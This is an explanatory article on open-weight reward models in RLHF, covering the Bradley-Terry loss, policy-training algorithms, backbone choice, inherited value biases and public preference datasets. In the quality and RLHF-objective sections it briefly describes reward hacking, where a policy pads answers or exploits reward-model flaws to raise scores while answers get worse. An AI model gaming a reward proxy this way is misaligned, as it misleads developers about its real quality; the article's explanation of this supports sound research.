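# Open-weight reward models and what their quality means for reinforcement learning from human feedback

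## What is a reward model, and what is it used for?

A reward model is a language model that scores answers to a prompt, as a stand-in for human judgement. It takes a prompt and a possible answer and usually returns a single number, which is higher for answers people are more likely to prefer. Developers use these scores to train or steer a second language model, the policy, which writes the answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to write answers that score higher under a reward model that has learned from human preferences. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is the best-known early example, and RLHF is now a common late stage in building chat assistants.

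Many reward models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters (the numbers learned in training) and run, inspect or retrain the models. The term covers only the parameters. Some publishers also release their training data and code, while others keep both private.

### Pretrained models, instruction tuning and preference pairs

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, continues text well but answers questions unreliably. For example, it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. Developers therefore train it further on prompts paired with good answers. This supervised fine-tuning produces an instruction-tuned model, which responds to requests and usually serves as the starting policy in RLHF.

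Example answers are expensive to write, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, and qualities such as politeness or creativity have no single correct answer for a model to copy. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The underlying difficulty, which Lambert (2025) describes in the preference data chapter of a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that nobody can write human preferences down as a precise loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. Records of what people preferred have to serve as a proxy.

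Human preferences are usually recorded as preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, with the better answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so it is worth checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The two answers differ in accuracy, length and caution, and the label does not record which of these differences mattered. A reward model has to infer this from many thousands of other pairs, and its inference can be wrong.

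### From comparisons to scores

Preference pairs contain no scores, only winners. The standard bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives every answer a hidden score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

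Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. Under these scores, people should prefer A about 73 times in 100.

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters so that the preferences in the dataset become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the human's actual choice:

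loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the human chose A, the loss in the example is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the human had chosen B, the same scores would have given a probability of 0.27 and a loss of about 1.31.

| Score of chosen answer minus score of rejected answer | Probability given to the human's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
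| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The loss falls more and more slowly as the gap widens. The push that a pair exerts on its two scores is proportional to one minus the probability in the middle column, so a pair with a gap of 3 in the right direction has little further effect, while a pair with a gap of 3 in the wrong direction has a large effect. The comparisons that the reward model still ranks wrongly or scores nearly equally therefore influence training the most.

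The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the probability at 0.73. Liu and colleagues write that pairwise data can identify only relative rewards. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning on its own, and scores from two separately trained reward models are not on a common scale.

The formula also assumes that everyone's choices follow a single scale of scores. If A beats B with probability 0.73 and B beats C with probability 0.73, each score gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2 and A must beat C with probability 0.88. Annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, so their combined choices may not fit this pattern. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring such differences can bias the estimated rewards. Some researchers give each annotator a separate reliability parameter or fit scores to individuals or groups, but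 a single shared scale remains the default.

### The RLHF objective

Once the reward model exists, its parameters normally stay fixed and attention turns to the policy. The training goal has two parts:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π writes to it, and π₀ is the policy before this stage, usually the instruction-tuned model. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers, and maximising it makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second term subtracts a penalty for moving away from π₀, measured by the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. This divergence is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ more. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

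The penalty exists because the reward model is imperfect. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, the policy may drift far from its starting behaviour and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. The starting policy at least writes sensible text, and staying near it keeps the answers close to the kind the reward model can score with some accuracy.

The exact solution shows how the two terms trade off. For a given prompt, the policy that maximises the objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting policy was equally likely to write the two answers with scores 1.2 and 0.2, the best policy favours the first by 2.7 to 1 when β is 1, by 7.4 to 1 when β is 0.5, and by about 22,000 to 1 when β is 0.1. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the spread of a reward model's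 scores affects the policy as well as their order. Actual training runs take a limited number of small steps and usually stop well short of this solution.

### Four ways to use the scores

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the dominant algorithm in early large-scale RLHF. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each one. Another model, the value function, estimates the expected score, and training makes the policy more likely to write answers that score above the estimate and less likely to write those that score below it. PPO also limits how much a change in any answer's probability can count towards a single update, which prevents sudden large changes in the policy. The method is computationally demanding because it requires fresh answers throughout training and a value function alongside the other models.

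Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value function. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the group's average serves as the expected score. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3, so the last answer becomes more likely, the first two become less likely, and the third stays about the same. The standard version also divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. In effect, the reward model compares answers within the group, so the policy learns nothing from a group whose scores are all identical.

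Best-of-N sampling does not change the policy's parameters. The policy writes N answers, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 100 reward models, used 16 answers per prompt. The reward model only has to give a good answer the highest score, so the order of the other answers doesn't matter. The method takes extra compute at the time of use, because every request requires N answers. Developers can also fine-tune a model on the winning answers, a method known as rejection sampling, which Meta used in building Llama 2 and Llama 3.

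Online direct preference optimisation (online DPO) turns the reward model's scores back into preference pairs. Ordinary DPO has no separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution given above to express an answer's reward through the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and under the starting policy. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the policy, so developers can train the policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs. The drawback is that the answers in a fixed set often come from other models or from an earlier version of the policy. In online DPO, the current policy writes two or more answers to each prompt, the reward model marks which is better, and the policy trains on that pair before the cycle repeats. Training uses only the reward model's label, so the size of the gap between the scores has no effect.

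### When a program cannot check the answer

Some tasks do not need a learned reward. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can compare the policy's answer with it, and if the task is to write code, a computer can run the code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks in place of a reward model, and has become central to training models that reason at length. One advantage is that a correct check gives the policy no mistaken preference to exploit.

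Although a program can check that a reply avoids the letter "u", it cannot check much of what people ask for, such as whether a letter of condolence is tactful or an explanation suits a beginner. Developers therefore combine automatic checks with reward-model scores. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained reasoning models of 8 and 14 billion parameters in a sequence of stages, using rule-based checks for mathematics, execution-based checks for code, and reward-model scores for general alignment and creative writing. RLHF came first, before the stages with checkable tasks. It made the answers less wordy and, according to the paper, also improved the models' reasoning, a benefit that went far beyond fitting them to people's preferences. This suggests that a reward model is useful even in training models meant mainly for mathematics and programming,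 though the evidence comes from one training recipe.

The line between the two kinds of task is also not always clear. When Malik and colleagues assembled mathematics questions for their benchmark, they checked every item by hand because automatically extracting the final answer from a worked solution was too unreliable. A program that misreads a correct answer gives the policy a wrong reward, just as a faulty reward model would.

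### Who publishes open reward models

Training a good reward model requires many comparisons, and collecting them from people is expensive. The leading commercial laboratories collect their own and rarely release the data or the resulting reward models. A university group or small company that wants to run or study RLHF usually starts from a reward model that someone else has published.

The strongest open-weight reward models that Malik and colleagues tested in 2025 included several from Skywork, a Chinese AI developer, and others from the American company Contextual AI and from individual researchers. The Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit research institute in Seattle where most of the RewardBench 2 team work, trained and released its own. NVIDIA has published the Nemotron-Cascade models together with their training data. Nearly all of these groups use another organisation's language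 model as the backbone, most often Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. Anyone who downloads a reward model therefore usually inherits choices from at least two organisations, the one that trained the backbone and the one that chose the preference data.

### Three meanings of quality

A reward model can be good in three ways, and a model that is good in one way may not be good in the others.

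The most familiar sign of a good reward model is that it ranks answers correctly, giving the better of two answers the higher score. Benchmarks mostly measure this as accuracy, the share of test comparisons the model gets right. Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary for successful RLHF but does not guarantee it.

Clear separation concerns the size of the gaps between scores. Two reward models could put the same three answers in the same order, one with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the other with 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Their accuracy would be identical, but with β at 0.1, the best policy under the first model would favour the top answer over the middle one by a factor of about 22,000, compared with only 1.1 under the second. The spread that matters for training is reward variance, which is measured across the answers that the policy is likely to write to the same prompt. A reward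 model may separate a very good answer from a very bad one and still give nearly equal scores to everything a particular policy produces.

Reliability under training is the hardest of the three to test in advance. A benchmark contains a fixed set of answers, but training keeps changing what the policy writes, in whatever direction raises the score. If the people who labelled the preference pairs slightly preferred longer answers, the reward model may have learned to favour length, and the policy can then raise its score by padding its answers. A flaw that affects few benchmark items can therefore end up affecting most of the policy's output. Past some point, the score may keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called overoptimisation.

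## How is an open-weight language model turned into a reward model?

Developers turn an existing language model into a reward model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number, then training the model on preference pairs. The new layer is tiny, so what the reward model can judge well depends mostly on the original language model and the training data.

### Replacing the output layer

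A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and recalculates that list in every layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a common backbone, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Normally, a final linear layer converts the last hidden state into one score for each of roughly 128,000 possible next tokens. Developers remove this layer and attach a reward head, which is a linear layer with only one output:

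r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the hidden state after the backbone has processed prompt x and answer y, and w is a list of learned weights, one for each number in h. The head multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. For Llama 3.1 8B, the head has about 4,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion in the backbone.

The head uses the last token's hidden state because it is the only one that can reflect the whole answer. Most open language models process text from left to right, so a token's hidden state can reflect only that token and the ones before it.

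Before scoring, software arranges the conversation in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. An instruction-tuned backbone was trained with its own template, so the reward model should use the same one in training and afterwards. Reasoning models also produce a long stretch of working before the reply. For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues removed the working and scored only the final reply. If the model never finished its working, they scored the whole unfinished text. Such texts usually received low scores because the reward model's training data contained nothing like them, and this usefully discouraged the policy from rambling.

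*reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining the internals of reward models, tracked the gap between chosen and rejected answers across the layers of a widely used 8B reward model from Skywork. The gap reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers.

### Training on pairs

In each training step, the model scores the chosen and rejected answers separately with the same parameters. The two scores go into the Bradley-Terry loss, and the training algorithm adjusts the head and usually the backbone. Neither score depends on the other answer, so the finished model can score a single answer even though it learned only from comparisons.

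Two recent open projects used this plain recipe at very different scales. NVIDIA trained one large reward model for Nemotron-Cascade. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a series of much smaller models trained on over 300 times as many pairs.

| Setting | Nemotron-Cascade | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters |
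| Preference pairs | 82,000 | 26 million |
| Batch size | 256 | 10,240 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The batch size is the number of pairs that contribute to each update of the parameters, and the learning rate controls how large the update is. NVIDIA trained its model for one epoch, or one pass through the data, which took only about 320 updates. One pass through the Skywork data takes about 2,500. The Skywork team used batches of 256 in early experiments. Increasing the batch size to 10,240 let the model reach the same final performance sooner, with about 35% less computation. The team also allowed conversations of up to 16,384 tokens, long enough to fit most of its examples in full.

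Smaller groups can spend far less. One common way to save money is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the backbone's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones that modify its calculations.

### Why the scores have no natural zero or scale

Training determines only the difference between a reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a cooking question and subtracting 5 from the score of every answer to a legal question would not change the loss. An average score of 3 on one prompt and −2 on another therefore does not mean that the policy did better on the first. This is not a problem for GRPO and best-of-N sampling, which compare answers to the same prompt, but it is a problem for a developer who keeps only the training examples that score above a fixed threshold.

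The scale of the scores is nearly as arbitrary. If people choose answer A over answer B in 90% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1, or about 2.2. But in most datasets each comparison is labelled only once, which isn't enough to tell whether people would choose A 90% or 99% of the time. If the model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss. How far the scores spread therefore depends partly on the learning rate, the length of training and the number of wrong labels.

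The mismatch is even larger between models trained with different objectives. *reward-lens* compared the Skywork model with ArmoRM, a reward model of the same size that learned from numerical ratings. The typical score gap between chosen and rejected answers was 4 to 10 units for Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. A penalty strength β that suited one model in the RLHF objective would be wrong for the other by a factor of about 100.

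Developers work around this by using relative scores. Malik and colleagues converted scores to ranks before comparing reward models. Wang and colleagues wanted to penalise answers that switched to another language, but because scores were unbounded, no fixed score was certain to be low enough. They gave those answers the lowest score in the current batch minus 10.

### Changes to the head and the loss

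Many developers have tried to improve on a single score and the plain loss, for example by scoring several attributes separately. Some datasets include ratings of each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A head with one output per attribute can learn to predict these ratings by regression, which minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the ratings. A developer can then see whether an answer scored badly for being wrong or for being long.

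RLHF still needs a single reward, so the attribute scores have to be combined. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, searched for the fixed set of weights that ranked the most held-out pairs correctly. ArmoRM, introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), instead uses a small gating network to set the weights of its 19 attributes according to the prompt. Correctness can then count for more in a physics question than in a request for a poem. Training the attribute layer took little compute because the ArmoRM team froze the backbone of an existing Bradley-Terry reward model, saved the hidden states and fitted the new layer by linear regression on a CPU.

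ArmoRM kept the backbone of the earlier reward model, FsfairX, so comparing the two is a fairly good way to test the new head and the ratings used to train it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues ran both on seven benchmarks. RewardBench, the oldest and most popular of these, tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher in 2,985 comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. ArmoRM scored 90.4 and FsfairX 84.7. But ArmoRM did worse on several other benchmarks, including one that measures agreement with real users' choices (60.6 against 63.1), and the averages over all seven were almost identical, at 67.4 for ArmoRM and 67.5 for FsfairX.

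Another approach is to predict a distribution of scores, which, unlike a single score, can show whether people would broadly agree about an answer or be divided. QRM, which Nicolai Dorka published in 2024, uses quantile regression to estimate several points of the distribution, such as its median and its upper and lower ends. Its results in the Skywork team's tests follow the same pattern as ArmoRM's. The version with a Gemma-2-27B backbone scored 94.4 on RewardBench, about level with Skywork's plain reward model of that size. It scored 52.3 on the benchmark of real users' choices, where random guessing would score 50, and averaged 65.0 over the seven benchmarks, compared with 71.2 for the plain model.

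Liu, Zeng and colleagues concluded that none of the altered losses or architectures beat the plain version on Gemma-2-27B. They limited this claim to that series of models, and the evidence for it is thin. Their results include only two modified models of this size, QRM and LDL-Reward, and LDL-Reward trailed the plain model by just 0.2 points. The plain and modified versions were also close among 8B models. More strikingly, the whole Skywork-Reward-V2 series used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and its 8B model outscored every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks. The team credits its data, which people and language models checked together. Altered losses may still help in some settings, but they have not produced gains of that size.

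### Rewards without a reward head

A model trained with DPO already implies a reward for every answer:

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + c(x)

where π(y|x) and π₀(y|x) are the answer's probabilities under the trained and starting policies, and c(x) is an unknown constant for each prompt. An answer scores highly if DPO made it much more likely. This turns any published DPO model into a reward model at no extra training cost, as long as its starting checkpoint is also public. Scoring is more expensive, since both models have to process each answer.

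Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, note that the same formula applies to almost any two language models, whether or not one was trained from the other with DPO. They also found that the formula can produce a large difference in reward for a word that neither model is likely to write. For example, if one model gives a word a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the logarithm of the ratio is about 6.9. They corrected for this by weighting each difference by the word's average probability under the two models. The Skywork team's comparison of open reward models includes no DPO model, so it doesn't show how well implied rewards would do on the newer benchmarks.

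### Small bidirectional models

*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) makes a more radical change and replaces the left-to-right backbone with ModernBERT, a family of encoders with 150 or 400 million parameters. An encoder is trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, which often makes it good at classifying text for its size. Pan first tried attaching a classification head, as in an ordinary reward model, but had more success with a fill-in-the-blank question. The model, TinyRM, received the prompt and both answers, followed by a statement about which answer was better, with the key word left blank.

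Pan trained separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety. On RewardBench, the 400-million-parameter specialists scored 91.2 on reasoning and 89.3 on safety, against 90.6 and 92.8 for a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The chat specialist did much worse, scoring 78.8 against 89.7, though more training on conversations raised its score to 83.9. Specialisation was important, since a single model of the same size trained on all three kinds of data averaged 75.6, compared with 86.4 for the specialists, and scored slightly below even the 150-million-parameter specialists.

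The comparison with the larger model is not quite fair, as Pan acknowledges, because TinyRM processes the two answers together, while an ordinary reward model has to score each one alone. This design also makes TinyRM less convenient for RLHF, because it outputs a preference between two answers, whereas PPO needs a score for each. TinyRM is stronger evidence that a very small model can compare answers in a narrow domain than that one could replace a general reward model.

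### How much the backbone matters

In December 2024, half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench were built on Llama 3 models. Ahrabian and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 was a good default by training reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They trained each one on the same small dataset, HelpSteer2, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. Within each size group, the best alternative beat the Llama model by 3% to 14%. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models performed best most consistently.

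Testing 40 backbones takes a lot of compute, so Ahrabian and colleagues also looked for an easier way to predict which ones would make good reward models. Scores on many common language-model benchmarks correlated at 0.8 or more with reward-model performance, but the top few models on a given benchmark were often not the top few reward models. Combining scores from two coding tests, a safety test and an instruction-following test with the number of parameters gave better predictions.

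In the most extensive controlled study, Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, varying the backbone, learning rate, number of epochs and preference data. The data came from the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 project (270,000 pairs), an earlier Skywork collection (80,000 pairs) or both. Some of the backbones were the institute's own versions of Llama 3.1, which are also called Tulu 3. The next table shows the best result for each backbone on RewardBench 2, where a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. All the models in the table were trained on both datasets.

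| Backbone | Average | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 68.2 | 57.9 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after supervised fine-tuning | 72.2 | 67.8 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 76.1 | 69.9 | 88.4 |

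Malik and colleagues describe the Llama Instruct models as strong backbones overall, although Qwen has the highest average among the smaller models. When they trained on only one of the two datasets, Llama 8B led Qwen by about 6 points. Qwen's small lead after training on both comes entirely from one domain, a set of 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Llama averages 72.1 across the other five domains, compared with 70.4 for Qwen.

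Qwen's strength is in maths, where the 7B Qwen model beats both 70B models and even the pretrained Qwen model is well ahead of every 8B Llama model. Qwen models are also known for solving maths problems well, so the ability seems to carry over from writing answers to judging them. The lead over the larger Llama model is narrow, though. The scores are 71.6 and 69.9, a difference of about three prompts out of the 183 in the maths domain.

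### What instruction tuning adds

Instruction tuning the backbone raised the average score by about 8 points for Llama 8B and 5 for Qwen 7B. Ahrabian and colleagues found an even larger effect on the original RewardBench, where a reward model built from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9 and one built from the fine-tuned Tulu version scored 84.2. Most of the gain came from safety and from difficult chat comparisons, where the pretrained version was barely better than chance.

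After supervised fine-tuning, Tulu 3 went through DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The two studies disagree about whether these later stages made it a worse backbone. Ahrabian and colleagues report that the stages lowered scores by 3% to 5%. Malik and colleagues found almost no change, with averages of 68.2 after fine-tuning and 68.7 after each later stage. They trained on about 350,000 pairs, many times more than HelpSteer2 contains, and perhaps the larger dataset made up for whatever the later stages had removed. In their results, safety scores fell from 89.8 to about 86 while factual accuracy rose, and they saw the same changes in the abilities of the Tulu models themselves.

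Reward models also show a slight bias towards text from their own backbone. Malik and colleagues collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and had reward models with different backbones rank them. Those with a Llama backbone ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Qwen and Tulu. The preference data also made some difference, but the effect of the backbone remained when reward models were trained on the same data.

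### Size, reasoning models and extra epochs

NVIDIA's experiments for Nemotron-Cascade compared backbones of different sizes and types, using RewardBench scores.

| Backbone | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.98 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 93.22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 93.56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 95.15 |
| WorldPM-72B | 94.08 |
| Qwen3-14B, without thinking | 91.72 |
| Qwen3-14B, with thinking | 46.38 |

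Larger reward models perform better. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters adds only 3 points to an already high score, but this removes about two fifths of the errors. Wang and colleagues also observed that the smaller reward models gave more weight to an answer's style and less to its overall quality, which matters more once a policy starts training on the scores.

WorldPM is a version of Qwen2.5-72B that had already been trained on 15 million preference pairs. NVIDIA's reward model initially did better starting from WorldPM than from the ordinary instruction-tuned model, but ended up slightly worse.

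Qwen3-14B, which can either reason at length before replying or reply immediately, gave the strangest result. In thinking mode it scored below 50, the score expected from random guessing, and it scored 29 on ordinary chat. A score that low means the model regularly rated the worse answer higher, so the cause was probably more basic than a weak backbone. Wang and colleagues suspected that their preference data did not suit thinking mode. Switching thinking mode off raised the score to 91.72, still below Qwen2.5 at the same size. They suggest that Qwen3's training concentrated on maths and code at the expense of general preferences.

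Qwen3 can nevertheless serve as a good backbone. The Skywork team's reward model built on Qwen3-8B scored 93.7 on RewardBench, and the 1.7B version scored 90.3. How backbones rank depends on the training data. When the team trained several backbones on its curated data, the averages over seven benchmarks were 75.4 for Qwen2.5-7B, 79.3 for Qwen3-8B, 82.8 for Gemma-2-9B and 85.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama had ranked below Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 in the tests by Ahrabian and colleagues. A developer with a new dataset therefore cannot safely rely on anyone else's ranking. The choice of backbone also depends on the policy, since a reward model from a different lineage than the policy can work poorly in PPO.

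NVIDIA's team tried longer training and found that one epoch worked best. This is the traditional advice, because a reward model that repeats its data may start to memorise the pairs. But eight of Malik and colleagues' 18 best reward models had trained for two epochs. In one configuration, the average on RewardBench 2 rose from 60.0 after one epoch to 63.5 after two, then fell to 61.9 after three. At a learning rate about seven times higher, the average fell with each epoch, from 55.6 to 52.9 to 49.8. Two of their runs with the same listed settings differed by about 1 point, so the 3.5-point gain is probably real, but some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. A second epoch is worth trying at a low learning rate, but a third rarely is.

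### Values inherited from pretraining

A reward model also inherits preferences from its backbone. Christian and colleagues studied these in ten leading reward models with Llama or Gemma backbones. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This ranks all possible one-word answers without sampling any text. Earlier work by some of the same researchers compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", and the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love".

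To measure such differences, Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They checked how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency (individual goals, such as success and ability) or communion (relationships with others, such as love and friendship). For the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

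The results were less clear for a second word list, which covered five moral concepts. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models also ranked the words higher when the question asked for the worst thing. Part of the difference for these three concepts may therefore reflect how readily a model produces certain words, whatever the question.

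The differences between agency and communion were already present before any reward training. Christian and colleagues found them in the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma models gave to the same words, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions. They used the implied-reward formula to calculate what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. "Freedom" scored highest of all tokens, and "Love" scored lowest except for a formatting symbol. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models tested, and the gap generally grew with model size.

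To test whether preference training removes such leanings, the team trained its own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. With Skywork's collection of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. The team also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset. More data narrowed the gap, and the source of the data made little difference, but the gap became small only at around 100,000 pairs. NVIDIA's 82,000 pairs are fewer than that, but the 100,000 figure comes from much smaller models and may not apply to a 72B one.

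More training data may not always remove the differences between backbones. Reward models built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than those built on Gemma, and training on 100,000 pairs did not close their gap with either the Gemma or the Llama models. A large gap also remained between the Llama and Gemma versions of a reward model called GRM, even after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, GRM's training is designed to preserve the backbone's ability to generate text, and this may have preserved the backbone's leanings as well.

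Single words are a narrow test, although Christian and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which longer answers showed similar patterns. They measured the reward models' scores but did not train a policy on them. A policy that writes whole paragraphs might learn a strong preference for freedom over love, or almost none.

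## Which preference data are open reward models trained on?

Most open reward models learn from public collections of preference pairs, which differ mainly in who judged the answers. Some collections use paid annotators, others use a stronger language model, and a few use votes from a website's users. Developers often combine several collections and discard much of the combined data. A reward model learns whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, so it can pick up a judge's habits as well as their sound judgments.

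### Paid annotators

The first general-purpose collections were Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022) and Open Assistant (2023), a volunteer project. Both contain comparisons of answers from models that were weak by later standards, and neither project checked its annotators' work closely. NVIDIA collected its HelpSteer series more carefully. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs of answers, with each answer rated by annotators on five attributes. Developers usually treat the answer with the higher helpfulness rating as the preferred one.

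Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is larger and covers more subjects. It contains 40,476 pairs, of which 22% concern code, 20% are in languages other than English and 12% concern science or mathematics. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged science answers needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people independently rated each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not consult a language model.

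Annotators often disagree about which answer is better. Suppose five people rate a pair −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3. NVIDIA's procedure keeps the three ratings that agree most (2, 2 and 3) and rounds their average, which gives a label of 2 in favor of the second answer. NVIDIA dropped pairs whose closest three ratings differed by more than 2 points, and left pairs with an average of zero out of training. This filtering removes many careless ratings, but also some honest disagreement. In the example, two of the five people preferred the first answer, but the final label doesn't reflect their ratings. The filtering also partly explains the high agreement that NVIDIA reports (a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect).

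The instructions given to annotators also matter. NVIDIA asked its code annotators to consider comments and coding style, which are important in real software. A reward model trained only on the code pairs then chose correctly in only 54.8% of the coding comparisons in JudgeBench, a benchmark where only correctness counts, compared with 66.7% for a model trained only on the science pairs.

Length is a more common problem. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained one reward model on the English pairs and another on the multilingual pairs. The English model preferred the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was long. The multilingual model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. Different companies supplied the annotators for the two sets, and many of the prompts came from different sources, so it is hard to say what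 caused the difference.

### Stronger models as judges

Many open datasets use a language model's judgements to avoid the cost of human labels. The most influential is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which contains 63,967 prompts. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. GPT-4 then read all four answers together and used a written standard to score each one from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving reasons for its scores. The pool deliberately included weak and strong models from the same families, because a style that appears in both good and bad answers is less useful to a reward model as a shortcut.

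UltraFeedback's recipe became common. Several models answer each prompt, a language model judges the answers, and a rule picks two of them to form a pair. The Tulu 3 preference mix follows the same general pattern, as Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) explain in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

GPT-4's labels are sometimes wrong. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that GPT-4 picks the right answer in only 86.0% of RewardBench comparisons. It also tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it, and a reward model trained on its labels can learn the same preference.

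Cui and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on their UltraFeedback labels agreed with people in 66.8% of comparisons, averaged over four datasets. Adding human-labelled data raised this to 71.0%, but the added data came from three of those four datasets. On the fourth, agreement hardly changed (65.1% and 65.2%). The human labels seem to have taught the model the habits of particular groups of annotators more than preferences that hold across groups.

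### Curated mixtures

Developers can also select the most useful parts of existing datasets. For *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) kept about 82,000 of roughly 378,000 public preference pairs, a set usually known as the Skywork 80K.

| Source | Pairs kept | Labelled by |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | ArmoRM, a reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People |
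| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | People |

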